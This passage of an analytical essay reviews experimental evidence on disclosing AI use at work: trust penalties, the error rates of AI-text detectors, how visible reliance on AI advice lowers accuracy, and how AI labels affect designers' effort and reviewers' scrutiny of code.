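Workers have good reason to expect a penalty for disclosing AI use. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, summarised for their university in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor had graded with AI, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20 per cent when they learned that the designers had used it. Trust fell even when people disclosed that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output.

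Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. Whether this gives people a reason to disclose depends on their chance of being caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust in an analyst falls by 20 points if she discloses and by 40 if she is exposed. If she cares only about her reputation, she does better to stay silent whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. A rule that makes exposure more damaging but no more likely may change very little.

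People judge AI users' character as well as how far to trust them. They see AI users as less competent and less motivated, according to Niszczota and Grützner's summary of Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), so the common worry about looking lazy has some basis. Heavy users are judged more harshly than light ones. This is a problem for graded attribution, because the analysts who use AI most risk the harshest judgment if they report it.

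Workers may nonetheless prefer a graded form. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would tell colleagues about tasks they had done with AI. Some feared that a bare label would erase their own contribution and preferred to describe how they had used the tool. The survey had 52 complete responses, largely from heavy AI users in the researchers' own networks, so it can't show how common this preference is. It also doesn't show that the audience would respond as the workers hope. When Schilke and Reimann tested gentler wordings, which gave workers roughly the chance to explain that these respondents wanted, the penalty remained.

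Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, studied the workplace penalty for disclosing AI use. They hired two master's students as junior analysts to write four research briefs for fictitious clients without AI, then revise each one with ChatGPT. Mid-level managers at a large consulting firm rated both versions, and the researchers told a randomly assigned group of them which version involved ChatGPT. Of the 92 managers who completed the experiment, 43 had been told.

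Managers who weren't told whether analysts had used ChatGPT couldn't tell the versions apart. They thought the analysts had used it in 78 per cent of the briefs where they had and in 73 per cent of those where they hadn't. They also rated the ChatGPT versions 0.39 points higher on a seven-point scale. Managers who were told rated them only 0.17 points higher, which could be chance. The difference between the two groups of managers could also be chance, so the experiment provides only weak evidence that disclosure lowers the perceived quality of the work.

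The evidence about effort is stronger. Informed managers estimated that the ChatGPT version had taken about a quarter less time than the unaided one. It had actually taken longer, because the analysts wrote the unaided brief first and then revised it with ChatGPT. That's an unusual way to use ChatGPT, so the managers' estimate might have been right for ordinary work. But an analyst whose manager sets her workload by such estimates has a reason to keep quiet about using AI, even if the manager admires the result.

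Disclosure did benefit the firm. Among uninformed managers, those who worried most about false information and leaks of client data were the least willing to let analysts use ChatGPT. Among informed managers, that link largely disappeared. However, the researchers decided what to disclose, so the experiment shows how managers respond to accurate labels, not whether analysts would supply them. Even when managers were accurately told that the analysts hadn't used ChatGPT, they thought the analysts had in 44 per cent of cases.

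A department can make honesty less risky for employees by limiting who sees the record. The reviewer who checks chapter two needs the form, but the manager who decides on the analyst's promotion usually doesn't. Yang and colleagues also recommend rewarding AI-assisted work without discounting the effort behind it. No trial has counted truthful statements before and after either measure was introduced, but each addresses a loss that the experiments have documented.

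### Embarrassment, judgment and memory

Some people would under-report their AI use even if disclosing it had no negative consequences, because of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. This bias affects answers to anonymous questionnaires as well as to managers. One of Wei and colleagues' respondents "would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". The bias also affects the surveys that researchers use to judge how much AI use goes undisclosed. If people understate their use there too, the true gap between use and disclosure is larger than it looks. A department that wants a realistic value of u for its Bayes calculation could ask staff how many of their colleagues use AI. Staff can answer that without incriminating themselves, though they may guess badly.

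Writers can also sincerely believe that they have nothing to disclose. For *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 Americans a short description of a text written with AI help and asked them, in the role of either writer or reader, whether disclosure was necessary. When the AI had taken the lead in the writing, the odds of saying yes were 79.7 per cent lower for those in the writer's role than for those in the reader's. The difference in percentages would be smaller. For example, if 80 per cent of readers had said yes, about 45 per cent of writers would have done so.

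The gap nearly vanished when the writer had steered the AI closely towards a definite plan. Readers then thought disclosure less necessary, and writers thought it slightly more so. This is a problem for a rule that relies on writers' judgment, because writers and readers disagree most about text that the AI largely shaped, which is where readers most want disclosure. Fang and colleagues suggest that writers may take too much credit for a good result, or may have stopped noticing AI that is built into their writing software, but they didn't test either explanation. The amount of effort the writer had put in made no significant difference, so hard work doesn't seem to explain why writers think disclosure is less necessary than readers do.

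A rule can leave less to the writer's judgment by listing the uses it covers, as the kernel guidelines do. Most computer science conferences don't do this. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 conferences, most modelled on those of four professional societies. None of the four societies specifies what details a disclosure must contain, and two do little more than tell writers to disclose any use.

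People may also misreport their AI use because they misremember it. In the experiment that Ahmetoglu and colleagues review, writers confused the AI's ideas with their own after a week, and an academic author may fill in the journal's form months after the first draft. By then she may remember that ChatGPT tidied her English but not that it also suggested the paper's central comparison. She could also credit the model with an idea that was her own. A promise of leniency won't help her remember, but a note made on the day would. An institution investigating a false statement should also consider faulty memory, because from the outside it looks the same as a lie.

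### Detectors, warnings and automatic records

Institutions that don't trust people's statements can try to check them with a detector. The number of honest people this harms depends on the false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the detector flags. Evanko and Di Natale found a rate of 0.22 per cent in submissions that predate ChatGPT, with 40 of 18,467 abstracts flagged. In the study of *JAMA Network Open*, the detector flagged between 0 and 2.2 per cent of papers in each month before tools like ChatGPT became popular. Among 10,000 honest authors, 0.22 per cent means 22 false accusations and 2.2 per cent means 220.

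Detectors also miss people who used AI. The one in the *JAMA Network Open* study flagged only 40 per cent of the papers whose authors acknowledged using a language model, perhaps because some had used it too lightly to reach the detector's threshold. If authors used AI in 3,000 of 10,000 papers, and the detector caught 40 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 2.2 per cent of the rest, it would flag 1,200 papers correctly and 154 wrongly. About one flag in nine would be false, and the detector would miss 1,800 papers that used AI. Rates like these are good enough to estimate how common AI text is across a journal, but they are a poor basis for punishing anyone without further evidence, such as drafts or an author's inability to explain her own argument.

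Even when a detector correctly flags AI use, that doesn't prove that someone broke the rule. The AACR's detector couldn't distinguish text that AI wrote from text that it translated or edited. It flagged authors at institutions in English-speaking countries less than half as often as others. Investigations based on its results would therefore mainly target people writing in a second language, some of whom had help that many journals exempt from disclosure. He and Bu also warn that their own word-based methods may mistake the phrasing of non-native speakers for AI.

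*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a survey of contribution rules in popular open-source projects, found that 137 of them, or 48.8 per cent of the AI policies it examined, require contributors to disclose AI use. Some projects enforce disclosure without waiting for proof. Deno, a platform for running JavaScript programs, doesn't penalise AI use but rejects contributions on "suspicion of undisclosed AI usage". This is easy for maintainers, who may turn down a patch for almost any reason. A university couldn't fairly deny a student a degree on suspicion alone, since a student who wrote every word herself has no obvious way to disprove it.

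The threat of detection may lead writers to disguise AI text instead of disclosing it. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned 12 of them beforehand that a detector would scan the result. Other people then compared pairs of pieces, one from each group, and judged the warned writer's piece to be the human one 54 per cent of the time. The warned writers had copied from the chatbot almost as closely as the others, and no measured feature of the text explained the judges' preference. Tabach assigned writers alternately instead of at random, attached no consequences to detection, and treated 1,999 judgments of the same 41 documents as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The experiment doesn't establish whether warnings lead writers to disguise AI text, and it didn't let them disclose their AI use.

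Software can record AI use automatically, so that no one has to guess at it or rely on people to admit it. *The Invisible Agent Problem* (2026) describes a setting that Microsoft added to VS Code in February 2026, which adds a co-author line when a programmer saves AI-generated code. The setting was off by default, which made it a convenience for people who already meant to disclose their AI use. Turning such a setting on for everyone produces far more records, but some may be false, like the Copilot credits that Microsoft had to reverse.

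An employer's log covers only the employer's tools. An analyst who expects a penalty can use a chatbot on her own phone and paste in the result, and her work will look unaided in the log. Logging may also raise legal questions. Yang and colleagues describe a January 2024 ruling by the Hamburg Labour Court that an employer who lets staff use ChatGPT through private accounts isn't monitoring them if it doesn't know who uses it, when or how. An employer that records every prompt could hardly rely on that reasoning.

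The log is most useful for helping an honest analyst remember what she did. Software could draft the disclosure form from her session while she still remembers the work, and she could correct it and add anything she did elsewhere. This would help if she forgets details or is confused about what the form requires. It wouldn't stop an analyst from deliberately hiding her AI use. To discourage that, a department has to change how it treats analysts who disclose theirs.

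## What visible AI use does to effort and reliance

Software can count how often people accept an AI's answers, so an employer needn't depend on their honesty. Almog's field experiment used a count like this. Freelancers used the AI less and made more mistakes if they knew that an evaluator would see how much they relied on it.

### A count the evaluator can see

Almog hired the 450 freelancers in July 2025 through Upwork, an online labour market. All were experienced and based in the United States. Each sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bears, clocks and trucks. After choosing a category, the worker saw the AI's recommendation. If the two differed, she could keep her answer or switch to the AI's, but not choose a third. Almog truthfully told everyone that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time.

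The job paid $10, and Almog promised to invite 30 per cent of the workers back at double the rate, guided by scores from a human-resources specialist. A third of the workers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy. The rest knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer, and Almog told half of this second group that the specialist had heard about their strong record on Upwork. Everyone knew that the specialist had been told to favour the people likely to be most accurate if they did the same AI-assisted task again, so nobody had a reason to turn down good advice.

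The two groups with visible reliance behaved almost identically, so Almog combined them:

| Outcome | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer (all images) | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched to the AI's answer (only where it differed from the worker's) | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Time on first answer | 21.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds |
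| Time deciding whether to switch | 10.1 seconds | 9.4 seconds |

Visibility reduced switching by 4.3 percentage points, or 14 per cent, and final accuracy by 2.7 points. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance, and neither faded over the 50 images. Workers also spent about two seconds, or 10 per cent, longer on their first answers, although the evidence for this is weaker. Those answers did not detectably improve, so there is no sign that extra effort made up for using the AI less.

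Workers relied on the AI less when their reliance was visible, but there is no sign that automation bias fell, because the recommendations they still accepted were no more likely to be right. Almog checked whether they had become more selective by taking the recommendations that workers with hidden reliance had accepted and reversing 14 per cent of them at random. The AI's advice had raised those workers' accuracy by 23.8 points. After the random reversals the gain was 20.4 points, almost exactly the 20.3 points that workers with visible reliance achieved, so the extra rejections seem to have been no better than random.

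Few workers in either group finished with an accuracy above the AI's 85 per cent. The share was 24.7 per cent when reliance was hidden and 18.5 per cent when it was visible.

### What an abandoned switch costs

The figures for switching and accuracy cover the same 22,398 answers, so dividing one difference by the other gives a cost per switch. For every 100 images, workers with visible reliance switched 4.3 fewer times and got 2.7 fewer answers right:

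2.7 / 4.3 = 0.63

Eight abandoned switches therefore led to about five fewer correct answers. Dividing by the eight-point drop in the second row of the table would be a mistake, because that row leaves out every image on which the worker and the AI agreed.

The true loss of accuracy may be larger. Workers whose reliance was visible gave first answers that were 0.8 points more accurate, possibly by luck. If so, that difference made the loss look smaller than it was. Comparing how much each group gained from the AI's advice avoids this problem. The gain was 3.5 points smaller when reliance was visible, or 0.81 correct answers lost per abandoned switch. These figures all have a margin of error, so rule-writers should treat the loss as roughly between a half and one correct answer per abandoned switch.

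The cost is this high because the AI was so much better than the people it was advising. No worker was more accurate alone than the AI. For any tool, the average effect of abandoning a switch is:

change in accuracy = chance that the person's own answer is right − chance that the AI's answer is right

Suppose the housing analyst's model summarises an evaluation correctly 90 per cent of the time, and she does so 70 per cent of the time when reading in a hurry. Each time she replaces the model's summary with her own, the chance of a correct summary falls by 20 percentage points. But if the model's citations are right 50 per cent of the time and hers are right 90 per cent of the time, each replacement raises the chance of a correct citation by 40 points. If making her reliance visible leads her to do more of both tasks herself, the report's citations could improve while its summaries get worse.

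A department should therefore find out whether its staff follow a tool too much or too little before it makes their reliance visible. The workers in Almog's study followed theirs too little even when their reliance was hidden. They scored 79.1 per cent, but would have scored 85 per cent by accepting every recommendation.

### Why the workers held back

Almog's workers expected the evaluator to mark them down for using the AI, despite the instructions to judge only accuracy. To see where this belief came from, Almog asked 93 returning workers, all from the groups with visible reliance, to act as evaluators. Each scored 20 profiles showing another worker's accuracy and reliance. Evaluators would earn more if the worker they were paired with did well in the second job, and giving a worker a high score made being paired with that worker more likely.

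The evaluators penalised reliance on AI anyway. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and an extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36 points. Accepting three more recommendations therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. This penalty is hard to justify as a forecast of performance in the second job, since that job would offer the same kind of AI help. Having recently been evaluated themselves didn't make the evaluators more forgiving.

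Almog's model of the worker's decision shows how a penalty like this leads a sensible person to give worse answers. Let *p* be the worker's confidence in her own answer, *κ* the chance that the AI is right, and *λ* the penalty for switching, measured in correct answers. When the AI's answer differs from hers, she does best to follow these rules:

Reliance hidden: switch if *p* < *κ*

Reliance visible: switch if *p* < *κ* − *λ*

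With the AI's overall accuracy of 0.85 and the evaluators' penalty of 0.36, the confidence a worker needs to keep her own answer drops from 0.85 to 0.49. A worker who is 60 per cent sure that a blurred shape is a bear would therefore keep "bear" when the AI recommends "dog". Doing so lowers her expected accuracy on that image by 0.25 but avoids the penalty of 0.36, so her expected score rises while the employer gets a less accurate answer on average. The numbers are only illustrative, since the AI's recommendations aren't all equally reliable.

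Almog expected that reassuring the specialist about the workers' records would reduce the effect, but it didn't. Switching fell by 4.6 points among workers who knew about the reassurance and by 4.0 points among workers whose reliance was visible without the reassurance, a difference well within chance. Some workers said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. A manager who praises her analysts before reviewing their AI logs could likewise lead them to use less AI. But the reassurance was about the workers' general quality, and Almog didn't test a promise that the evaluator would ignore reliance or a scoring system that left it out.

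Workers seem to have been most afraid of looking unsure of themselves. After the task, Almog let them choose one sentence for their public feedback on Upwork, saying that they worked hard, were skilled, or had confidence in their own judgment. Of the workers who believed the feedback would also say whether they had used the AI more than average, 25.8 per cent chose confidence, compared with 11.9 per cent of those whose reliance was hidden. Hard work was the most popular choice in both groups. Almog had reminded the workers who expected disclosure that heavy reliance might concern future employers, so their choices partly reflect that reminder.

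Making AI use visible can reduce people's reliance on it even when they don't risk losing work. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which 220 people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, did the same kind of task. Their bonus depended only on whether one randomly chosen answer was right. Everyone then joined a video call of a minute or two to hear the result. Half of them knew that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with other people's. This half switched to the AI's answer on 39.5 per cent of images, with an accuracy of 78.2 per cent, compared with 44 and 80.9 per cent for the rest. For each switch they abandoned, they got about 0.6 fewer answers right, close to the figure from Upwork.

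Almog calculates that these participants gave up advice that was 85 per cent accurate for their own answers, which were right about 25 per cent of the time. Their own answers were probably even less accurate. When a person and the AI agree, they are usually both right, so the AI must be wrong more often than average when they disagree. The 0.6 gap between the AI's accuracy and the person's then implies that the person was wrong more often too. In this experiment the effect appeared only among participants from ethnic minorities. The larger Upwork experiment found no difference by ethnicity, so it would be premature to design a rule around that result.

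### Designers who expected a label

Almog's evaluator saw a number that changed every time a worker switched, but under many attribution rules the audience sees only a label saying that AI was involved. In *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, Jussupow and colleagues (2026) studied how designers work with an image generator when they expect that kind of label.

In the first experiment, design students used an AI generator to make two pictures on the theme "What Is Beauty?" They had to assume that viewers wouldn't know about the AI for the first picture but would for the second. The researchers interviewed them about how they had worked. Nine students had developed a strong idea of their own for the first picture and three for the second. Five had followed the generator's ideas for the first picture and eleven for the second.

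Every student made the unlabelled picture first, so these differences are hard to interpret. The students were learning the tool during the exercise, and their average rating of their own expertise rose from 6 to 34 out of 100. They spent 4.7 hours on the first picture and 3.6 on the second, excluding one student whose times were far higher. People who had learned the tool or grown tired of the theme would have worked faster even without a label. A student who had just finished a realistic portrait might also have wanted to let the generator produce something strange.

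The second experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning each designer to one condition. Designers recruited online made a picture called "A Portrait of a Good Life" for a panel of judges. Some expected judges who had experience generating images with AI, and others expected judges who had none. Within each group, some knew the judges would be told about the AI and the rest knew they wouldn't. With the inexperienced panel, designers who expected disclosure used 31.9 per cent fewer words in their prompts and reported 13.9 per cent less effort, according to Rhein-Main-Universitäten's *When Transparency Changes Creativity* (2026), an account from the researchers' universities. With the experienced panel, the differences were small and could be due to chance.

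The second experiment is much better evidence, although a short prompt isn't a reliable sign of low effort. Designers who did little more than retype the task averaged 10 words per prompt and rated their effort at 5.1 out of 7. Designers working towards a definite picture they had in mind averaged 48 words and rated theirs at 5.0. The result is more convincing because reported effort fell along with prompt length.

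The evidence that designers left more to the AI is weaker. According to the abstract of *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, most creators withdrew from the creative process when they expected disclosure. The researchers sorted the designers by how much of the picture's concept came from the human. Among those expecting an inexperienced panel, a majority of the labelled group (12 of 23) left the concept largely to the AI, compared with 9 of 24 in the unlabelled group. The gap was wider among designers who gave the AI the least direction, with eight in the labelled group and three in the unlabelled one. With an experienced panel, the difference was reversed, with 5 of 24 designers in the labelled group and 13 of 30 in the unlabelled one. Groups this small can differ considerably by chance.

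### Fear of going unrecognised, or the work of hiding AI

Jussupow and colleagues argue that designers contribute less because they fear the audience won't recognise their creative contribution. Before the second experiment, the team registered a related prediction (H2a) that designers would expect a label to make their pictures seem less creative, and would expect experts to judge the pictures more kindly than laypeople would. The data didn't support this prediction. A label made no detectable difference to how original, appealing or good the designers thought an inexperienced panel would find their pictures.

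The label did change how much effort the designers expected the panel to credit them with. With the inexperienced panel, their estimates fell by about one point on a seven-point scale, and their guesses of how long the panel would think they had worked fell by 44 minutes. This result is closer to the researchers' explanation than H2a was, because a designer can expect people to like her picture even if they think she barely worked on it. But the designers answered these questions after finishing. Those who expected a label had already put in less effort, and they may have thought the panel would notice. In that case, the lower effort caused the low expectations, rather than the reverse.

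The explanation also seems to have come after the first results. *All just in your head?*, Heigl's earlier summary of the first experiment, reports that designers delegated more to the AI but doesn't mention a fear of going unrecognised. For the second experiment, the team registered three rival predictions: effort would shift between stages of the work, fall, or stay the same. The fall in effort matched one of them, which is weaker support than if the team had predicted only a fall.

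The students' interviews suggest another explanation, that some of the effort on the unlabelled picture went into hiding the AI. Ten students took care to avoid the generator's mistakes on that picture, and none did on the labelled one. The number who worked to keep the details realistic fell from twelve to one. A label that saves designers this work would reduce their effort without discouraging them. It would also make little difference with an experienced panel, whose members might recognise an AI image anyway. However, the themes of the pictures differed less in the second experiment, so hiding the AI probably isn't the whole explanation.

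Whichever explanation is right, expecting disclosure changed the pictures the designers made. When designers expected disclosure, lay viewers rated their pictures as more original but less appealing, whether or not the viewers saw a label.

### Why a count and a label might have opposite effects

Workers in Almog's study relied on the AI less when others could see their use of it, while designers in Jussupow's seem to have relied on it more. One possible reason is that a worker can lower a visible count of her AI use by relying on it less, but a label that says only whether AI was used stays the same however much of her own work she adds. Rhein-Main-Universitäten point out that "AI-generated" can describe an almost fully automated image or one whose maker shaped both the idea and the execution.

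This is an interpretation, because neither experiment compared the two kinds of attribution on the same task. It fits into a simple formula for whether a person gains by doing more of the work herself:

net benefit = *Q* + (*V* × *s*) − *C*

Here *Q* is what the change in the quality of the work is worth to her, *C* is the value of what she gives up to make the extra effort, and *V* is what full recognition for that effort would be worth to her. The term *s* is the share, from 0 to 1, of the extra work that the audience recognises. It is near 1 with an accurate graded attribution but near 0 with a binary label, because the audience may then credit any sign of care to the AI. With no attribution, *s* is somewhere in between, because people guess at effort from the result.

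Suppose the housing analyst is deciding whether to rewrite chapter three. In made-up units, she values the better chapter at 3, full recognition at 4, and avoiding the work at 5.

| What the reader sees | Share recognised (*s*) | Net benefit of rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Graded attribution | 1 | 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 |
| No attribution | 0.75 | 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 |
| Binary label | 0 | 3 + 0 − 5 = −2 |

She rewrites the chapter under a graded attribution or none, and leaves the model's draft alone under a binary label.

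The formula also applies to Almog's worker and her blurred bear. Keeping her own answer reduces quality, so *Q* is −0.25. The evaluator sees that she didn't switch, which is worth 0.36, and keeping the answer takes almost no effort. The net benefit is 0.11, so she keeps the worse answer. Graded attribution rewards whatever is counted, and Almog's version counted switches, which are a poor measure of how much a person contributes.

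The explanation can also account for the experienced panel. If designers thought experts could spot skilled work in the picture itself, *s* would stay above zero with or without a label. A label didn't detectably change how much effort designers expected experts to credit them with, which is consistent with this explanation. But the result is also consistent with people hiding their AI use, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

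The two experiments also differ in ways unrelated to the kind of attribution. In Almog's, the images had right answers, and the workers were competing for a second job and answered before seeing the AI's answer. The designers were making a picture of the good life, which has no right answer, and they had to use the AI, so they couldn't avoid the label by working alone.

An analyst in a real department can usually choose how much to use AI. A binary label harms her reputation as much for one AI-written paragraph as for fifty. If the tool saves her only a little time, she may give it up or hide her use of it. If it saves her a lot, she accepts the label and then has no further reason to limit her use. A binary rule could therefore divide a department into people who avoid AI and people who use it for nearly everything, while average use hardly changes. This is still a prediction, because none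 of the experiments described here let people choose how much to use AI.

A graded attribution encourages people to contribute more only if the audience gives them credit for the extra work. In 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* found that people rated creative writing lower whether they believed AI had written it or only helped with it. If readers treat the two cases much alike, *s* could be close to zero even for a detailed statement, and the analyst would have no more reason to rewrite her chapter than under a plain label.

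In *Computational Creativity in the AI Era*, an editorial in the journal that published Jussupow's study, Ding, Gopal and colleagues (2026) nevertheless draw a design lesson from the study. They argue that disclosure should describe the human's part rather than be a "binary tag". They suggest showing how many versions the creator went through, how she steered the AI and which ideas she rejected. The advice is reasonable, but Jussupow's experiments didn't test such a label. Almog's result also gives a reason for caution about showing the number of versions, because people will generate more if evaluators admire a high number. A description of what the analyst changed and why is harder to inflate, and it gives the reader something to check.

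### Colleagues who see the label but don't use the tool

A label on a draft may also affect how much people who had no part in making it want to add. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) tested this in representative surveys of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants rated three slogans for a campaign encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but a randomly chosen half believed AI marketing software had written them, while the other half believed a marketing professional had. At the end, participants could suggest a slogan of their own.

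About 26 per cent of all participants offered a valid slogan, meaning one that at least two of the three researchers judged a genuine attempt. This measures whether people made an attempt, not how hard they thought about it. The AI label lowered the chance of a valid slogan by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13 per cent of the overall rate. It also made the task seem slightly less meaningful, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

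The drop in suggestions came mainly from the Dutch sample, where it was between 4.4 and 4.6 points. In the American sample it was less than one point and could be chance. The difference between the two countries could also be chance, so these results don't show that labels discourage the Dutch but not Americans. The combined figure is the best single estimate, though the American data alone would have given no reason to expect an effect.

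The comparison group saw the slogans credited to a human professional, so part of the gap could come from people feeling encouraged by a professional's work rather than put off by the AI label. An attribution rule usually adds an AI label where no source was named before, but this experiment had no group that saw slogans without a named source. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) comes closer to that comparison. Participants looked at example ideas, some of them from an AI, before submitting their own. Labelling the AI's ideas made no overall difference.

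In an experiment by Abel and Johnson (2025), people put in more effort after seeing an AI label. As Nikolova and colleagues describe it, 654 Americans read the beginning of a short story written by GPT-4. Some believed a human had written it, and others knew it was ChatGPT. They could then offer to pay money or spend time copying out text to read the ending. Among those who did the copying task, people who had seen the AI label copied about 19 per cent more words per minute.

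The conflict with the slogan result is less direct than it seems. Abel and Johnson measured copying only among people who chose to continue, and the label may have changed who they were. Suppose that 60 of 100 readers continue when they believe the author is human, and that 40 of them are keen and 20 half-hearted. If the AI label puts off the half-hearted 20, the average number of words copied will rise even though nobody is copying faster. The label didn't affect how much people would pay to finish the story, so the two groups may have been similar in size, but they could still have contained different people. Copying text also takes a different kind of effort from thinking of a slogan. Someone who believes a machine has already done the creative part might lose interest in adding an idea but still type just as fast.

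The participants in these two experiments judged or read labelled work (see the slogan researchers' Brookings summary, *When people think AI did the creative work*). None of them used AI for the task. The results therefore bear on the colleagues who receive the analyst's draft, not on whether she would try harder if she had to credit her model. If the slogan result carried over to an office, a draft labelled as AI-written would attract three or four fewer suggestions for every 100 colleagues invited to comment than one credited to a professional. But fewer suggestions from these volunteers wouldn't mean that a reviewer whose job is to check the draft, and who can't simply decline, checks it less carefully.

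## Whether attribution helps reviewers find errors

A reviewer can't decline to comment as a volunteer can, but he can read a labelled draft and still leave its mistakes in place. To remove the error about evaluation 17 from the housing report, he has to look at the passage, find that the evaluation reported higher rents instead of lower ones, and correct the text. An AI label could affect each step differently:

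share of errors corrected = share he looks at × share of those he finds × share of those he corrects

Suppose a reviewer looks at 60 per cent of the passages that contain errors, finds half of the errors in them and corrects 80 per cent of what he finds. He then corrects 24 per cent of all the errors. An AI label might lead him to look at 80 per cent of the passages but also make him trust the model more, so that he still finds half of the errors in them but corrects only 60 per cent of what he finds. He would still correct 24 per cent of all the errors. A study that timed his reading would show an improvement, even though he corrected no more errors than before.

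People sometimes see the right answer and fail to act on it. In a simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists read breast images alongside an AI's estimate of risk. When the estimate was wrong but the trainee still chose the correct diagnostic category, 19.4 per cent of decisions about the patient's care followed the AI anyway. The opposite mistake, a wrong category with the right care, occurred in only 4.3 per cent of evaluations.

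### Longer looks at labelled code

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. In two of the files, a comment marked one or two passages as the work of CodeForgeAI, an invented tool. The researchers had adapted all the code from human-written projects that predate ChatGPT. Each passage was labelled for some reviewers and not for others, which separates the effect of the label from that of the code's quality.

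Reviewers looked longer at labelled passages, and the difference grew as the code became more complex. They spent about 5 seconds more than the usual 15 on six lines with nested conditions, and 15 seconds more, an increase of 60 per cent, on a 25-line passage. The label made little difference for very short or simple code.

The extra time didn't come with closer reading. Khojah and colleagues measured how far reviewers' eyes jumped between resting points, since short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The jumps were about the same length with and without the label, although many reviewers said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. Jump length is a rough measure, because someone can read every line and still miss an error.

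The files contained planted faults, but the researchers told reviewers they wouldn't be assessed and didn't score whether anyone found the faults, so nobody knows whether reviewers caught more errors in the extra seconds they spent. Other evidence on the link between time and accuracy is mixed. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures supposedly extracted by an AI, and the time they took had almost no correlation with their accuracy. A statistical model that adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences did link more time to higher accuracy, but also to more changes to correct figures.

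Extra time has a cost if the reviewer's hours are fixed. The housing reviewer has time for 12 evaluations at 15 minutes each. If a label made him take 60 per cent longer, he would need 24 minutes for each and could get through only seven and a half. To catch as many errors as before, his chance of spotting an error in an evaluation he opens would have to rise by 60 per cent as well, for example from 50 to 80 per cent:

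12 × 0.5 = 7.5 × 0.8 = 6

That is a lot to ask of a label that doesn't tell him what to look for.

CodeForgeAI's label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 reviewers said they had used it. Some treated it as a specification and compared the code with it to check whether the tool had done what the programmer asked. Others read it first to understand what the code was for. Part of the extra time may therefore have come from using the prompt rather than from learning that an AI was involved. This is more encouraging for people who write attribution rules than the extra time itself, because a prompt gives reviewers something to check the work against.

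A label alone can change readers' opinions of the author without much changing their opinions of the content. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 people rated news items, health posts, travel descriptions and jokes, all written by people. When a label credited AI, they thought the creator was less qualified and had made less effort, but they rated the content as equally original and trustworthy.

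### Knowing what kind of mistake to expect

An earlier, smaller experiment found that knowing the source did help people repair mistakes. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, most of them students, three Java programs containing GitHub Copilot code with 12 bugs in total. For instance, Copilot had given the lion feathers in a program for managing a zoo. The researchers told a random half of the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing about its origin. Eleven of the 14 uninformed participants didn't realise that an AI had produced it.

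The informed group repaired 57.7 per cent of the bugs and the uninformed group 44.6 per cent. Each group had 14 people and 12 bugs, making 168 possible repairs, so the difference is about 22 repairs. The informed group did better on eight bugs, worse on one and equally well on three. If the information made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about one time in 25, which is reasonable but not strong evidence with groups this small.

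Everyone already knew the code had bugs, since their task was to find and fix them, but the information may have helped people anticipate which bugs to look for. In interviews, participants described Copilot as good at syntax and weak on logic and common sense, and one said he would check the logic of AI code and trust its repetitive blocks. The informed group also reported more effort and appears to have done more tracing of how parts of the program connected. But it also seems to have used Copilot more often, so some of its extra repairs may have come from the tool.

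Tang and colleagues measured repairs, which combine finding an error with correcting it. Khojah and colleagues measured neither, so the two results don't contradict each other. The experiments also differ in whether the attribution was true, which matters for a rule. Copilot had written the code in Tang's experiment, so participants who looked for its typical mistakes were looking for mistakes that were there. Khojah's experiment labelled human code as AI-written, so even if the researchers had counted the faults reviewers found, looking for an AI's typical mistakes might not have helped.

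If this is how labels help, their value depends on reviewers knowing which errors current models tend to make. Models have improved a great deal since Tang's experiment, and a reviewer looking for obvious errors, such as lions with feathers, won't find many in a report drafted in 2026. Reviewers would benefit more from knowing that a model summarising forty evaluations can reverse a finding in fluent, well-referenced prose.

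### Teachers and the harsh grade

A much larger experiment found that teachers corrected at least one kind of error less well when a grade was attributed to AI rather than to a colleague. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject. A list marked each of five answers as right or wrong, and below it was a grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers attributed this grade at random to a colleague or to an AI grading system, and each teacher then entered the grade she thought the work deserved.

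The 5 was always wrong. It was too harsh for teachers whose student had four answers right and deserved an 8, and too lenient for those whose student had one right and deserved a 2. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

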